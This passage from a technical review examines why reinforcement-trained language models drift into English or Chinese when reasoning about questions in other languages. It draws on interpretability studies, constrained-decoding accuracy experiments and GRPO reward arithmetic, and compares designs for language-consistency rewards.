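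Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $W_1$ reduces the vector from 1,024 numbers to 64 before $W_2$ expands it again. The researchers trained a separate set of adapters for each of German, French, Hebrew and Arabic, along with the model's input and output embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens).

For all four languages, few of the lens's top ten tokens were in the new language between the second layer and the last two layers, but the share rose sharply in the last two. Removing a single adapter usually made little difference, but removing one of the last two greatly worsened the predictions. This supports the lens result, since the model depended most on the adapters in the layers where the new language appeared.

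The English in the middle layers clearly came from pretraining, when the model saw only English. When Alabi and colleagues included 1% of the German data in pretraining, German became more visible in the middle layers but remained a minority until the end.

They also adapted mBERT, an older model trained on 104 languages, to four languages it had never seen, including Amharic and Khmer. In its middle layers, up to 60% of the top tokens were already in the new language. A multilingual base may therefore help a model use a new language in earlier layers, though mBERT differs from the English model in many other ways.

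The design also limits what the experiment shows about ordinary training. Frozen layers can't reorganise around Arabic, so the adapters have to work with the structure the model learned from English. The researchers found that this structure largely survived adaptation. If the whole model had continued to train, as Swallow did, more Arabic might have appeared in the middle layers.

*OpenSeal* started with two copies of OLMo 2, an English model pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens, and trained each on a further 34.7 billion. It updated all the weights and varied only the data. A quarter of the text was English from OLMo 2's earlier training data, which helps prevent forgetting. The rest was monolingual text in Southeast Asian languages and Chinese for one copy, and sentences in the same languages paired with English translations for the other.

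On the Chinese fill-in-the-blank task, the copy trained on translations kept more English in its late layers, especially layers 30 and 31 of 32. Around layer 30, Chinese overtook English only late in training in this copy, but early and abruptly in the copy trained on monolingual text. The copy trained on translations was also better at translating from English, with an average score of 31.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, compared with 24.2 for the other copy. A stronger English signal therefore does not always mean weaker multilingual ability.

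Pairing sentences with English may have strengthened the connection between the languages, as the developers suggest, but it also increased the amount of English. About half of the tokens in the translation run were English, counting both the paired sentences and the repeated text, compared with a quarter in the monolingual run. The amount of Chinese was probably similar in both, at around 2.5 billion tokens. The developers also trained a version that kept the English sentences but replaced their translations with unrelated text. Lens readings from that version would help separate the effect of pairing from the effect of more English, but the published comparison covers only the translation and monolingual runs.

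### Changing the mix from the start

Harrasse and colleagues came closest to directly testing the effect of each language's share of the pretraining data. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on text that ranged from 90% to 20% English, with the rest divided equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Each of these four languages therefore made up between 2.5% and 20% of the data. All the models used tokenisers trained on equal amounts of each language, so the tokeniser did not change with the mix.

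The researchers measured how evenly each feature was active across the five languages. In the 12-layer models, the middle layers had the most multilingual features, whatever the share of English. The model trained without English, on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, showed the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6.

The mix did affect how close that space was to English. As the share of English rose, the overlap between English features and those of other languages increased from 77% to 84%. But the non-English languages overlapped more with one another, at 89%. If the models simply converted every language into English, one might expect each language to share more with English than with the others.

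Harrasse and colleagues call the shared representation a "pivot language", but they measured shared features, not which language's words the middle layers favoured. Their largest model had about 178 million parameters, and the four-layer versions did not show the rise and fall in multilingual features. The experiment is good evidence that a shared space can arise without English, but weaker evidence about how much of the pretraining data must be English for it to become the default in a modern model.

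Giving each language an equal share of the training data didn't remove every advantage of English. Models trained on balanced data still performed better in English. Even a balanced tokeniser split Arabic words into smaller pieces, which the early layers had to reassemble before processing their meaning. A clean test would need to vary the share and the token count separately, as Foroutan and colleagues did, and then apply several probes and activation patching to the models.

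### Qwen and DeepSeek

Many studies of language mixing use Qwen and DeepSeek models, for which English is not the only plausible pivot. Zhang and colleagues describe Qwen's pretraining data as having a significant portion of English and Chinese, but do not give either share. Guo and colleagues describe the data behind DeepSeek-R1 as mostly Chinese and English, which does not specify the more common language.

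*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) uses performance as indirect evidence of the language mix in pretraining data. It argues that models reason best in languages that are common in that data. On a set of mathematics problems in 11 languages, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B did at least as well when reasoning in Chinese as in English. This makes a large Chinese share likely, but good Chinese mathematics data in later training could have the same effect. It would also be circular to infer the Chinese share from performance and then use it to explain why the models reason well in Chinese.

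The lens gives conflicting results for the Qwen family. Zhang and colleagues report no English output in the middle layers of Qwen1.5, unlike those of Mistral-7B, while Qian and Scherrer found an early default to English in Qwen3.5-9B. The models are several generations apart and the tasks were different, so a change in the data is only one possible reason. Without published figures for each generation's pretraining mix, it is also hard to say whether the mix explains why base models respond differently to GRPO.

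If these models behaved like LLM-jp, they would internally use Chinese or English, whichever was closer to the target language. That might explain a preference for Chinese in some East Asian languages, but not the Chinese-dominated traces that Lin and Jurgens found for Hindi, which is related to English but not Chinese.

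## Whether the language of reasoning affects accuracy

Pretraining can make English or Chinese a model's default, but a reward that depends only on the answer doesn't depend on that default. It can systematically favour a language only if responses that reason in that language are more often correct. Suppose that a share *s* of a model's responses to a Hindi question reason in English and the rest in Hindi, with accuracies $p_E$ and $p_H$. GRPO compares each response with the average for the same question, so an English response scores above that average, in expectation, by

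$$p_E - \left[s\,p_E + (1-s)\,p_H\right] = (1-s)(p_E - p_H)$$

If English and Hindi responses are equally accurate, neither scores above the average, and the share of English can change only by chance. If a fifth of the responses are in English and 50% of those are correct, compared with 40% of the Hindi ones, English responses score 0.08 above the overall average of 0.42 and Hindi responses score 0.02 below it. Training then makes English more common, whatever causes the accuracy gap.

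### Constrained decoding

To measure the gap, researchers can make a model reason about the same questions in different languages. Constrained decoding does this by masking tokens. Before the model draws its next token, the researcher sets the probability of every token outside an allowed set *S* to zero and rescales the rest:

$$P_{\text{mask}}(t) = \frac{P(t)}{A} \;\text{ for } t \in S, \qquad A = \sum_{s \in S} P(s)$$

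Here *A* is the probability that the model originally gave to the allowed tokens. If *A* is 0.99, the mask changes almost nothing. If *A* is 0.02, the model has to continue with a kind of token it would otherwise have produced one time in fifty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the masked and original distributions is ln(1/*A*), or 0.01 in the first case and 3.9 in the second. The model also predicts later tokens from text that includes the forced ones, so the effects can build up over a long trace.

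Masking a script is easier than masking a language, because English and French share many tokens, while Latin and Devanagari share no characters. But masking a script is less precise, since a Latin-only mask allows French and Hindi spelled in Latin letters as well as English.

### Knights and knaves

Wang and colleagues applied script masks to three distilled DeepSeek models, with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, as they attempted logic puzzles in six languages. In each puzzle, two to eight islanders make statements, and the solver must work out which of them are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. The mask covered only the reasoning trace, so the models could answer in any script. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models.

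| Prompt language | No mask | Own script only | Latin only | Han only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% |
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% |

For Hindi prompts, models gave 44–115% more correct answers when a mask restricted their reasoning to Latin script than when they reasoned without a mask. The 70-billion-parameter model gained the most, rising from 33% to 71% accuracy. Its accuracy was 3% when the mask allowed only Devanagari. The unmasked traces already mixed languages, so the baseline was not pure Hindi reasoning.

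Some of the Latin-only gain could come from traces that would otherwise never have finished. About a quarter of this model's unmasked Hindi traces never reached an answer, and Wang and colleagues counted these as wrong. But even if all of them had been right, the unmasked accuracy would have been only 59%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the native script is the worst choice for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and the best for English, French and Chinese. The evidence is strongest for Hindi. For Arabic, the native script was the worst of the three single scripts in every model, but on average only slightly worse than no mask. For Japanese, whose writing includes Han characters, a Han-only mask did worse than the full Japanese script in two of the three models.

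The three models' Devanagari scores of 3–6% are also suspiciously low, since guessing every inhabitant's identity would solve about 7% of the puzzles on average. The mask may therefore have broken many traces altogether, rather than just making the models reason less well.

Arabic prompts gave another strange result. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 35% with no mask, 37% when the mask allowed only Arabic script, 45% when it allowed only Han, and 81% when it allowed both. A simple ranking of languages can't explain this. Single figures from the experiment should therefore be treated with some caution, but all three models scored higher with Latin-only reasoning than with no mask on Hindi, Arabic and Japanese prompts.

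### Chinese, English and the choice of when to switch

Li and colleagues tested whether switching languages within a trace helps. They gave QwQ-32B-Preview the 500 mathematics problems of MATH500 in Chinese and masked English tokens outside formulas so that it reasoned only in Chinese. The model solved 90.6% of the problems without the mask and 85.0% with it. If the mask made no difference on average, a gap this large would be very unlikely (p = 0.0017).

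The result reversed on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, where Chinese-only reasoning was more accurate than unmasked reasoning. The model also solved more of these problems in Chinese (87.7%) than in English translation (84.3%), probably because such problems appear mostly in Chinese in its training data. Li and colleagues suggest that switching to English is a habit that usually improves the model's accuracy but lowers it on this test.

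They then tested individual switches. Where the model switched languages, they blocked the switch and let the model finish the problem. Where its choice of language was uncertain, they sometimes forced a switch. A switch counted as helpful if the answer was right only with it, and harmful if the answer was right only without it. Of 2,144 test cases from MATH500, 241 were helpful, 204 were harmful and the rest were neutral, so the average benefit of a switch was small. Many of the changed answers may have little to do with language, since any small change early in a long trace can alter how it ends.

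Switching could still improve accuracy if a model's hidden states can be used to predict which switches will help. Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict a switch's effect from the hidden states at five layers. During generation, the probe blocked switches it predicted would be harmful and forced those it predicted would help. Over five random splits of the problems into training and test sets, accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze, with standard deviations of 1.01 and 2.12.

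These gains are encouraging but small. Each Gaokao test set had only about 24 problems, so a gain of 2.92 points amounts to less than one extra correct answer. A probe trained on one dataset also improved accuracy on the other by 2 to 3 points, which makes it less likely that the gains were due to chance alone. In one intervention, the probe replaced the Chinese word for "expression" with the English "notation", which matched a term the model had just used in English.

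### Asking for a language instead of masking

In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a gentler method that leaves every token available. They began each trace with a sentence in the requested language saying that the model would think in that language, then let the model continue. They tested six models in 11 languages on problems from the AIME (a US high-school mathematics competition), graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and easier school mathematics problems from MGSM.

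An instruction alone often failed to make the model reason in the requested language. When asked in Japanese to reason in Japanese about AIME problems, a distilled 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used Japanese in only 9% of cases and Chinese in 80%. When asked in French to reason in French, it used English 97% of the time. Adding the opening sentence raised overall compliance on AIME from 46.3% to 97.9%, but accuracy fell from 25.5% to 17.0%. Accuracy also fell on GPQA, from 40.3% to 33.4%. On MGSM, where the model already complied 94% of the time, accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%.

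A second 32-billion-parameter model, Skywork-OR1, lost 15.2 points on AIME and 13.8 on GPQA, but only 3.5 on MGSM. Difficulty also matters for reinforcement learning, because GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from if every response to an easy problem is correct. A gap between languages can therefore affect training only on harder problems.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 100 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. When asked, the model then reasoned in Thai or Telugu almost always and in Japanese about 80% of the time, but its accuracy fell. With 250 examples, accuracy recovered only slightly. The solutions were machine translations, and they did not compare the results with those of a model fine-tuned on the same solutions in English. Some of the loss could therefore come from the fine-tuning itself.

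### Whether forcing does the damage

These methods may lower accuracy because they disrupt how the model normally generates text, whichever language they push it towards. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a hard mask may reduce performance for this reason.

In the table, restricting English prompts to Latin script and Chinese prompts to Han script lowered accuracy by only about one point each. The models would mostly have used those scripts anyway, so *A* was probably close to 1 at nearly every step. These results show that a mask does little harm when it changes very little, but they leave the objection open for masks that change a lot.

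The cases in which a mask raised accuracy are more informative than those in which accuracy fell. If forcing does damage, the Latin-only gains for Hindi and the Chinese-only gain on Gaokao Cloze would have been larger without it. Losses such as the 5.6-point drop on MATH500 and the near-total failure of Devanagari-only reasoning combine the effect of the language with any harm from the mask, so they may overstate the effect of the language.

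Accuracy also fell when Qi and colleagues used an opening sentence to set the language, which bars no tokens, so the loss isn't limited to masks. But the opening sentence still makes the model start its reasoning in a way it rarely would by itself. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared several ways of forcing a language on s1, a family of models fine-tuned to reason in English. Combining all of the methods brought the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models close to 100% compliance but gave the worst accuracy. Looser methods that allowed some English did better, particularly for low-resource languages. Because the stricter methods also left less English in the trace, the lower accuracy could come from the forcing itself or from the loss of English.

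### Models that have practised

A model trained to reason in a language does not need to be forced to use it. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters, using 11 training languages. One version of each model received a bonus for reasoning in English and, where possible, another received a bonus for reasoning in the prompt's language, in both cases only when the answer was correct. At test time, the models were free to use any language. When prompted in the language they had practised, the models trained to reason in the prompt's language did so in 94.9% of traces.

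English reasoning was still more accurate, but only by 1.3 to 4.1 points on average, depending on the model. The gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German. In some cases it was much larger than average. On easier mathematics problems, for example, the smallest Gemma model was at least 10 points more accurate when reasoning in English than in Spanish, Thai or Swahili.

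These gaps are smaller than many measured with forcing, so forced traces probably exaggerate how much accuracy a model loses by reasoning in another language. The experiment can't separate the effect of removing the forcing from the effect of practice. Dobler and colleagues left out languages in which a model wrote fewer than 2.5% of its traces at the start, because a reward can't reinforce something that almost never happens. For most of the post-trained Qwen3 models, this left only Chinese. The averages therefore exclude many of the cases in which the gap may be largest. Each model was also trained only once in each setting, so some of the smaller differences could be noise.

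An accuracy gap between languages that comes from lack of practice is as relevant to what causes language switches as any other gap, because a reward acts on the model as it is at that point in training. If the model reasons worse in Hindi only because it has seen few Hindi solutions, the reward will still favour English.

Training partly closed the gap in one case. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason entirely in Japanese, even about English questions. On most of the English tests, it was competitive with similar models that reasoned in English, but it fell behind them on the Japanese versions of GPQA and PolyMath, a mathematics test. The paper suggests that the cause was a shortage of Japanese training problems, since most of the problems were in English even though the reasoning was in Japanese.

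Other 2026 results are similar. *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, found that forcing Qwen3-4B to reason in the language of the prompt lowered its score by 2.17 points on average. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, found that models did at least as well with English reasoning as with native-language reasoning, especially in low-resource languages. One frontier model did almost equally well either way on MGSM, but that test is easy for strong models and may not reveal a gap that would appear on harder problems. *DeepSEA* changed the language of the instructions along with that of the reasoning, so its results don't isolate the effect of the reasoning language.

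### Understanding the question

A model that reasons in English must still understand the question in its original language. When reasoning only in Latin script, Wang and colleagues' models solved 59% of the puzzles when they were posed in Hindi and 82% when they were posed in English. The script of the trace can't explain the remaining gap, but the models may have reasoned in Latin-script languages other than English, and the translated puzzles may have contained errors.

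Mitra and Agrawal (2026), in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, measured the effect of the question's language without any reasoning trace by giving two models reading-comprehension questions and scoring the answer options directly. For the low-resource languages, Urdu and Yoruba, translating everything into English raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 46% to 85%, but made no difference to Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's main obstacle was evidently understanding the text. Comparing a Hindi question with its English translation can therefore show a large gap even if the language of reasoning has no effect, which is why the experiments above keep the question fixed.

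A model that reasons in English about a Hindi question has to translate at least part of it, and may make mistakes. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that English reasoning was generally more accurate, but traced a substantial portion of its wrong answers to translation errors that reasoning in the original language would have avoided. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which had models answer German questions from German documents, gives an example in which English reasoning dropped the umlaut from the name of a river, Südask, while German reasoning kept it. In this setting, reasoning in German reduced accuracy less than usual, but it was still no more accurate than the models' own English reasoning.

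The advantage of English may disappear for some questions. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that reasoning in the prompt's language lowers accuracy on hard reasoning problems but helps with questions about a particular culture. The Japanese model is a counterexample, scoring 86.7% on a test of everyday moral judgments from Japan, compared with 88.3% for the model it was trained from. It also did worse on moral questions translated from English, so its training, which focused on mathematics and code, may have reduced its accuracy on moral questions in general.

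### Traces that models write by themselves

Reinforcement learning rewards traces that the model writes without a mask. Lin and Jurgens looked for patterns in more than 80,000 such traces, including many from models they had fine-tuned to switch languages differently. Correct answers were more common when English dominated the trace and when the languages were more evenly mixed, but less common when the model switched very frequently. When they analyzed the first 7,000 or so traces and adjusted for the model, the resources available for the language and the difficulty of the question, the frequency of switching had no significant effect.

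Such correlations are hard to interpret because a model may switch languages when it is already struggling with a problem. Li and colleagues found that when QwQ-32B-Preview got stuck and switched completely, it often still failed to solve the problem. Blaming switching for those failures would confuse a symptom with a cause. Comparing many responses to the same question controls for question difficulty, and GRPO makes this comparison at every training step.

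## How reinforcement learning changes the language of reasoning

### DeepSeek-R1's language reward

R1-Zero's reward ignored language, and its traces mixed English and Chinese. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues reduced this mixing in the successor model by first fine-tuning the pretrained model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They then added the language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning, equal to the share of the trace's words that are in the target language.

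DeepSeek then used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples for another round of fine-tuning, and threw out traces that mixed languages. Any language consistency in DeepSeek-R1's traces therefore comes from fine-tuning and filtering as well as from the reward.

To isolate the effect of the reward, they trained a distilled 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The reward made little difference to performance in mathematics but slightly reduced performance in coding. Li and colleagues cite this loss as a sign that language mixing may help models reason. The loss is limited evidence for that claim because it was small and appeared only in coding, in a model much smaller than DeepSeek-R1.

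The reward doesn't solve the problem for every language. Guo and colleagues warn that DeepSeek-R1 may reason and answer in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese. They suggest that the pretrained model may get better results in its two main languages.

### Language mixing before and after RLVR

To find out which stage of training causes mixing, Li and colleagues compared released models on the Chinese version of MATH500:

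| Model | Latest main stage of training | Problems with a switch | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and RLHF | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and RLHF | 8.4% | 0.08% |
| R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with a language reward | 27.1% | 0.38% |

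In both families, the models trained with RLVR switched languages on more problems than those trained with only fine-tuning and RLHF. No model in the table switched on more than 0.6% of the English versions of the same problems, so nearly all the mixing was English in responses to Chinese prompts.

QwQ-32B switched languages on twice as many problems as the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B, but the share of its text in another language was only a third as large. Its traces were more than three times as long, which gave them more chances to include at least one English word. Length can't explain the figure for QwQ-32B-Preview, whose traces were only about 50% longer than the pretrained model's.

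R1-Zero switched languages on fewer problems than DeepSeek-R1, which is surprising because R1-Zero's developers had singled it out for language mixing. Li and colleagues suspect this is because they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so a switch with a 10% chance at some point in the trace will not appear there. Guo and colleagues found that greedy decoding makes long outputs repetitive and the results unstable, and they drew tokens at random instead.

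The second measure partly resolves the contradiction. R1-Zero averaged only about two switches per mixed trace, compared with about 16 for DeepSeek-R1, but more of its text was in another language. R1-Zero apparently wrote a few long passages in English, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote many short ones. A reward based on the share of words in the target language would have this effect, because a long English passage lowers the reward substantially and a single English term barely changes it.

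Released models differ in more than one stage of training, and Li and colleagues describe their conclusion that RLVR promotes mixing as preliminary. They also followed one model, Tina-Open-RS1, during training. Its developers started with a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and trained it further with GRPO. On English MATH500 problems, the share of responses that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 66% after 400 steps, 86% after 1,200 and 100% after 1,800.

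Up to step 800, the mixed responses scored 14 to 26 points higher than the monolingual ones. This advantage would have led GRPO to make mixing more common, as Li and colleagues argue. But at step 1,200 the monolingual responses scored higher, 61% to 56%, and yet all responses were eventually mixed. The reversal may be noise, since all the reported shares are multiples of 1/64 and each checkpoint may therefore have had as few as 64 responses, with only nine monolingual ones at step 1,200. This model also mixed languages often on English problems, which is odd because the larger distilled models in the same study never did.

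### How GRPO can favour a language

If a group of *G* responses to the same question has rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, GRPO gives response *i* an advantage equal to its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The whole response has a single advantage, so the choice to begin in English gets as much credit for a correct answer as the arithmetic does.

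For example, suppose that a model answers a Ukrainian question eight times. Six responses reason in Ukrainian, of which two are correct, and two reason in English, of which both are correct. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Half of the responses are correct, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Every correct response then has an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1. The averages for the two languages are

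$$\bar{A}_{\text{English}} = \frac{1 + 1}{2} = 1, \qquad \bar{A}_{\text{Ukrainian}} = \frac{2 \times 1 + 4 \times (-1)}{6} = -\frac{1}{3}$$

The two correct Ukrainian responses also become more likely, but the four wrong ones outweigh them.

Now suppose that every Ukrainian response earns a bonus λ, whether or not it is correct. If $p_E$ and $p_U$ are the shares of correct responses in the two languages, the average rewards are $p_E$ for English and $p_U + \lambda$ for Ukrainian. The difference between the average advantages becomes

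$$\bar{A}_{\text{English}} - \bar{A}_{\text{Ukrainian}} = \frac{(p_E - p_U) - \lambda}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_8)}$$

Ukrainian has a higher average advantage than English only if the bonus is larger than the accuracy gap, which is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 in this group. With a bonus of 0.5, English still has the higher average, at +0.30 compared with −0.10.

A bonus below the threshold can still help in the long run. With λ = 0.5, the correct Ukrainian responses have by far the highest advantage, about +1.5, because they earn both rewards. If this makes the model better at reasoning in Ukrainian, the accuracy gap shrinks, and the same bonus may later be enough.

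The advantage doesn't by itself determine how quickly the language changes. Treat the choice as a single decision, in which the model reasons in English with probability *s*, and let *z* be the log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). The average reward without a bonus is $J = s\,p_E + (1-s)\,p_U$, and its slope is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = s(1-s)(p_E - p_U)$$

The push towards English is about 25 times as strong when half of responses are in English as when 1% are, and there is none if no response is ever in English. A steady reward can therefore produce little change for a long time and then a rapid switch. This is only a sketch, because a real model makes many such choices with shared parameters.

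Little else in the training keeps the model reasoning in its original language. R1-Zero's training penalized the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, but the penalty's weight was only 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps. A gradual change of language would soon have become part of the reference.

### Three models and five languages

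Park and colleagues published the most detailed study of this effect, *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, in June 2025. They translated GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. They then trained three small instruction-tuned models with GRPO, one language at a time, and rewarded only correct answers.

To track the language of the reasoning, they removed the formulas and computed the target word ratio, the share of the remaining words that are in the language of the prompt. They identified each word's language by its script, which distinguishes Ukrainian from English well but would count Russian as Ukrainian.

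The table gives the target word ratio on GSM8K after training, with the gain in accuracy in percentage points in brackets:

| Training language | OLMo 2 (1B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.3% (+34.3) | 94.1% (+7.4) | 92.9% (+1.3) |
| Japanese | 2.3% (+45.4) | 96.4% (+6.6) | 95.8% (+7.5) |
| Korean | 14.3% (+39.9) | 82.4% (+14.5) | 94.3% (+3.5) |
| Thai | 1.4% (+27.2) | 84.1% (+16.3) | 8.3% (+31.7) |
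| Ukrainian | 0.3% (+37.8) | 0.3% (+17.1) | 99.3% (+4.9) |

The clearest case is Llama on Ukrainian problems, where it ended up reasoning almost entirely in English while its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%. Most of the switch to English happened between training steps 100 and 250, when accuracy also jumped. On one problem, the model reasoned in Ukrainian and got the answer wrong at step 100, then reasoned in English and got it right at step 200.

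Park and colleagues call this "cross-lingual collapse", a return to the language that dominated pretraining. OLMo 2, trained mainly on English, fits the description best, since it switched to English from all five languages. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 also switched to English from Chinese and Korean. Llama-3.1-8B did not switch from either, but the test did not include Ukrainian or Thai, so it doesn't show whether a larger Llama avoids the collapse.

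The gains in OLMo seem to come largely from problems that it could already solve in English. Before training in Chinese, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 46.4% of the test problems in both languages and another 35.8% only in English. After training, it solved 79.7% in both and 9.9% only in English.

### Why Thai and Ukrainian change places

Park and colleagues conclude that the switch is mild for languages with a lot of pretraining text and severe for those with little. But a single ranking of languages by resources can't explain why Qwen kept reasoning in Ukrainian but not Thai, while Llama did the reverse.

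The accuracy gap between English and the other language doesn't explain it either, at least as measured with translated prompts. Before training, Llama's accuracy was 26 points lower on Ukrainian problems than on English ones and 33 points lower on Korean ones, yet it kept Korean. Qwen had a 39-point gap for Ukrainian and kept the language almost perfectly. However, GRPO compares English and Ukrainian reasoning about the same Ukrainian prompt, so these gaps are not quite the ones that matter for training.

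The amount of English a model writes before training may be a better clue to which language collapses. Subtracting the reported changes from the final figures gives each model's starting share of English words. For Llama, it was 16.0% in Ukrainian and at most 8.8% in the other languages. For Qwen, it was 9.4% in Thai, 7.9% in Chinese and at most 1.5% in the rest. In both models, the language that collapsed was the one with the most English at the start. One would expect this if GRPO needs some English responses to reinforce.

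But the evidence for this is thin. It comes from only two cases, and a share of English words could reflect either a few fully English traces or many Ukrainian ones with English headings. A second table in the paper implies that Llama's Ukrainian responses were 97.9% Ukrainian before training, which would mean they contained almost no English.

Llama's results for Thai also show that a model doesn't always need to switch languages to improve. It gained 16.3 points while writing mostly in Thai, nearly as much as it gained by switching away from Ukrainian.

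### Harder problems

Qwen kept reasoning in Korean when Park and colleagues trained it on GSM8K alone, even after 2,000 steps. When they added harder problems from SimpleRL-Zoo, the share of Korean words in its reasoning fell from 94.0% to 14.5% on GSM8K and from 86.5% to 2.1% on MATH500. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 27.1% to 46.7%.

The accuracy gap is a natural explanation, because it tends to widen as problems get harder. If the model can solve a problem only in English, every response with a positive advantage is in English.

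Hard problems alone don't cause the switch. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen on Korean translations of worked solutions to the same two sets of problems. The model still wrote 94.5% of its words in Korean on MATH500, but its accuracy was only 30.9%.

The switch also carried over to questions outside mathematics. On a Korean general-knowledge test, the model trained on harder problems wrote 23.4% of its words in Korean, compared with 71.6% for the one trained on GSM8K. The first model was slightly more accurate, at 33.4% compared with 31.5%, but both scores are poor, so the change in language is much clearer than any benefit from it.

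### Keeping English out of the sample

GRPO can reinforce English only if English responses appear during training, so one way to prevent the switch to English is to make those responses rarer. Lowering the temperature makes the model favour its most probable tokens more strongly, and lowering the top-p setting excludes the least probable tokens.

Suppose a trace can open with either a Ukrainian word, with a probability of 98%, or an English one, with a probability of 2%. A group of eight responses then has a 15% chance of including at least one that opens in English. Reducing the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 cuts the English word's probability to about 0.8% and the group's chance to 6%. A top-p of 0.8 removes the English opening.

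Either change kept Llama's target word ratio in Ukrainian at 81–82%, with an accuracy of 64–66% on GSM8K, compared with 70.9% when the model switched to English. A third approach discarded any response that was at least half English and sampled again. This gave a ratio of 88.0% and an accuracy of 63.8%, without any reward for using Ukrainian.

Park and colleagues also tried two language rewards. The first added half of the target word ratio to the reward for a correct answer, and the second gave a fixed bonus of 0.5 to responses that were at least half in Ukrainian. The target word ratio was 81.6% with the first and 85.0% with the second, and accuracy was about 62% with both. The fixed bonus of 0.5 is larger than Llama's 26-point (0.26) gap between English and Ukrainian prompts, so its success is consistent with the threshold in the worked example.

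All of these runs were less accurate than the one that switched to English, but on GSM8K they still scored 8 to 12 points higher than the model before training. About half or more of the improvement on that benchmark was therefore possible without English. On the harder MATH500 problems, the runs with lower temperature or top-p reached 36–37%, hardly better than the 35.6% before training, whereas the run that switched to English reached 47.6%.

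Adding Korean problems to the Ukrainian training set did not help keep Llama in Ukrainian. Adding Korean, Chinese and English problems restored its target word ratio to 79.6%, but accuracy on MATH500 fell to 33.2%, below its starting level. The ratio may have recovered because the model saw Ukrainian prompts less often, so the switch away from Ukrainian had less time to develop. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, observed that language mixing was especially common when training prompts were in several languages.

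### Designing a language reward

Later work has used language rewards of different sizes and kinds. *ReasonXL* (2026), which trained models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish or French, gave 1.0 for a correct answer and up to 0.2 for language. The trace counted for 60% of the language score and the rest of the response for 40%. A German response with English reasoning therefore lost only 0.12, and could still earn a higher reward on average if English reasoning were more than 12 percentage points more accurate. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes CURE-Med, a medical model for 13 languages whose reward weights were 0.65 for correctness, 0.30 for language and 0.05 for format. The language reward could outweigh an accuracy gap of up to about 46 percentage points.

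An additive bonus has the disadvantage of also rewarding wrong answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, compared an additive reward with a "gated" one, where *C* is 1 for a correct answer and ℓ is a language score between 0 and 1:

$$R_{\text{add}} = 0.7\,C + 0.3\,\ell, \qquad R_{\text{gate}} = C\,(0.7 + 0.3\,\ell)$$

During training with the additive reward, 44–82% of the reward went to responses with wrong answers. Gating solves this by giving the bonus only to correct responses, but that weakens the protection for a language in which the model is often wrong. With gating, English has the higher average reward whenever accuracy in the target language is less than 70% of accuracy in English.

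*R3S* (2026) goes further and requires the target language for nearly all of the reward. A well-formed response in the target language earns 1 if it is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong, while a response in another language earns nothing. The next table applies these rewards to the eight responses to the Ukrainian question, assuming that each is entirely in one language and leaving out any points for format.

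| Reward | Average for Ukrainian | Average for English | Favoured language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.33 | 1.00 | English |
| Correctness plus a bonus of 0.2 | 0.53 | 1.00 | English |
| Correctness plus a bonus of 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | English |
| Correctness plus a bonus of 1 | 1.33 | 1.00 | Ukrainian |
| 0.7 for correctness plus 0.3 for language | 0.53 | 0.70 | English |
| The same weights, but gated | 0.33 | 0.70 | English |
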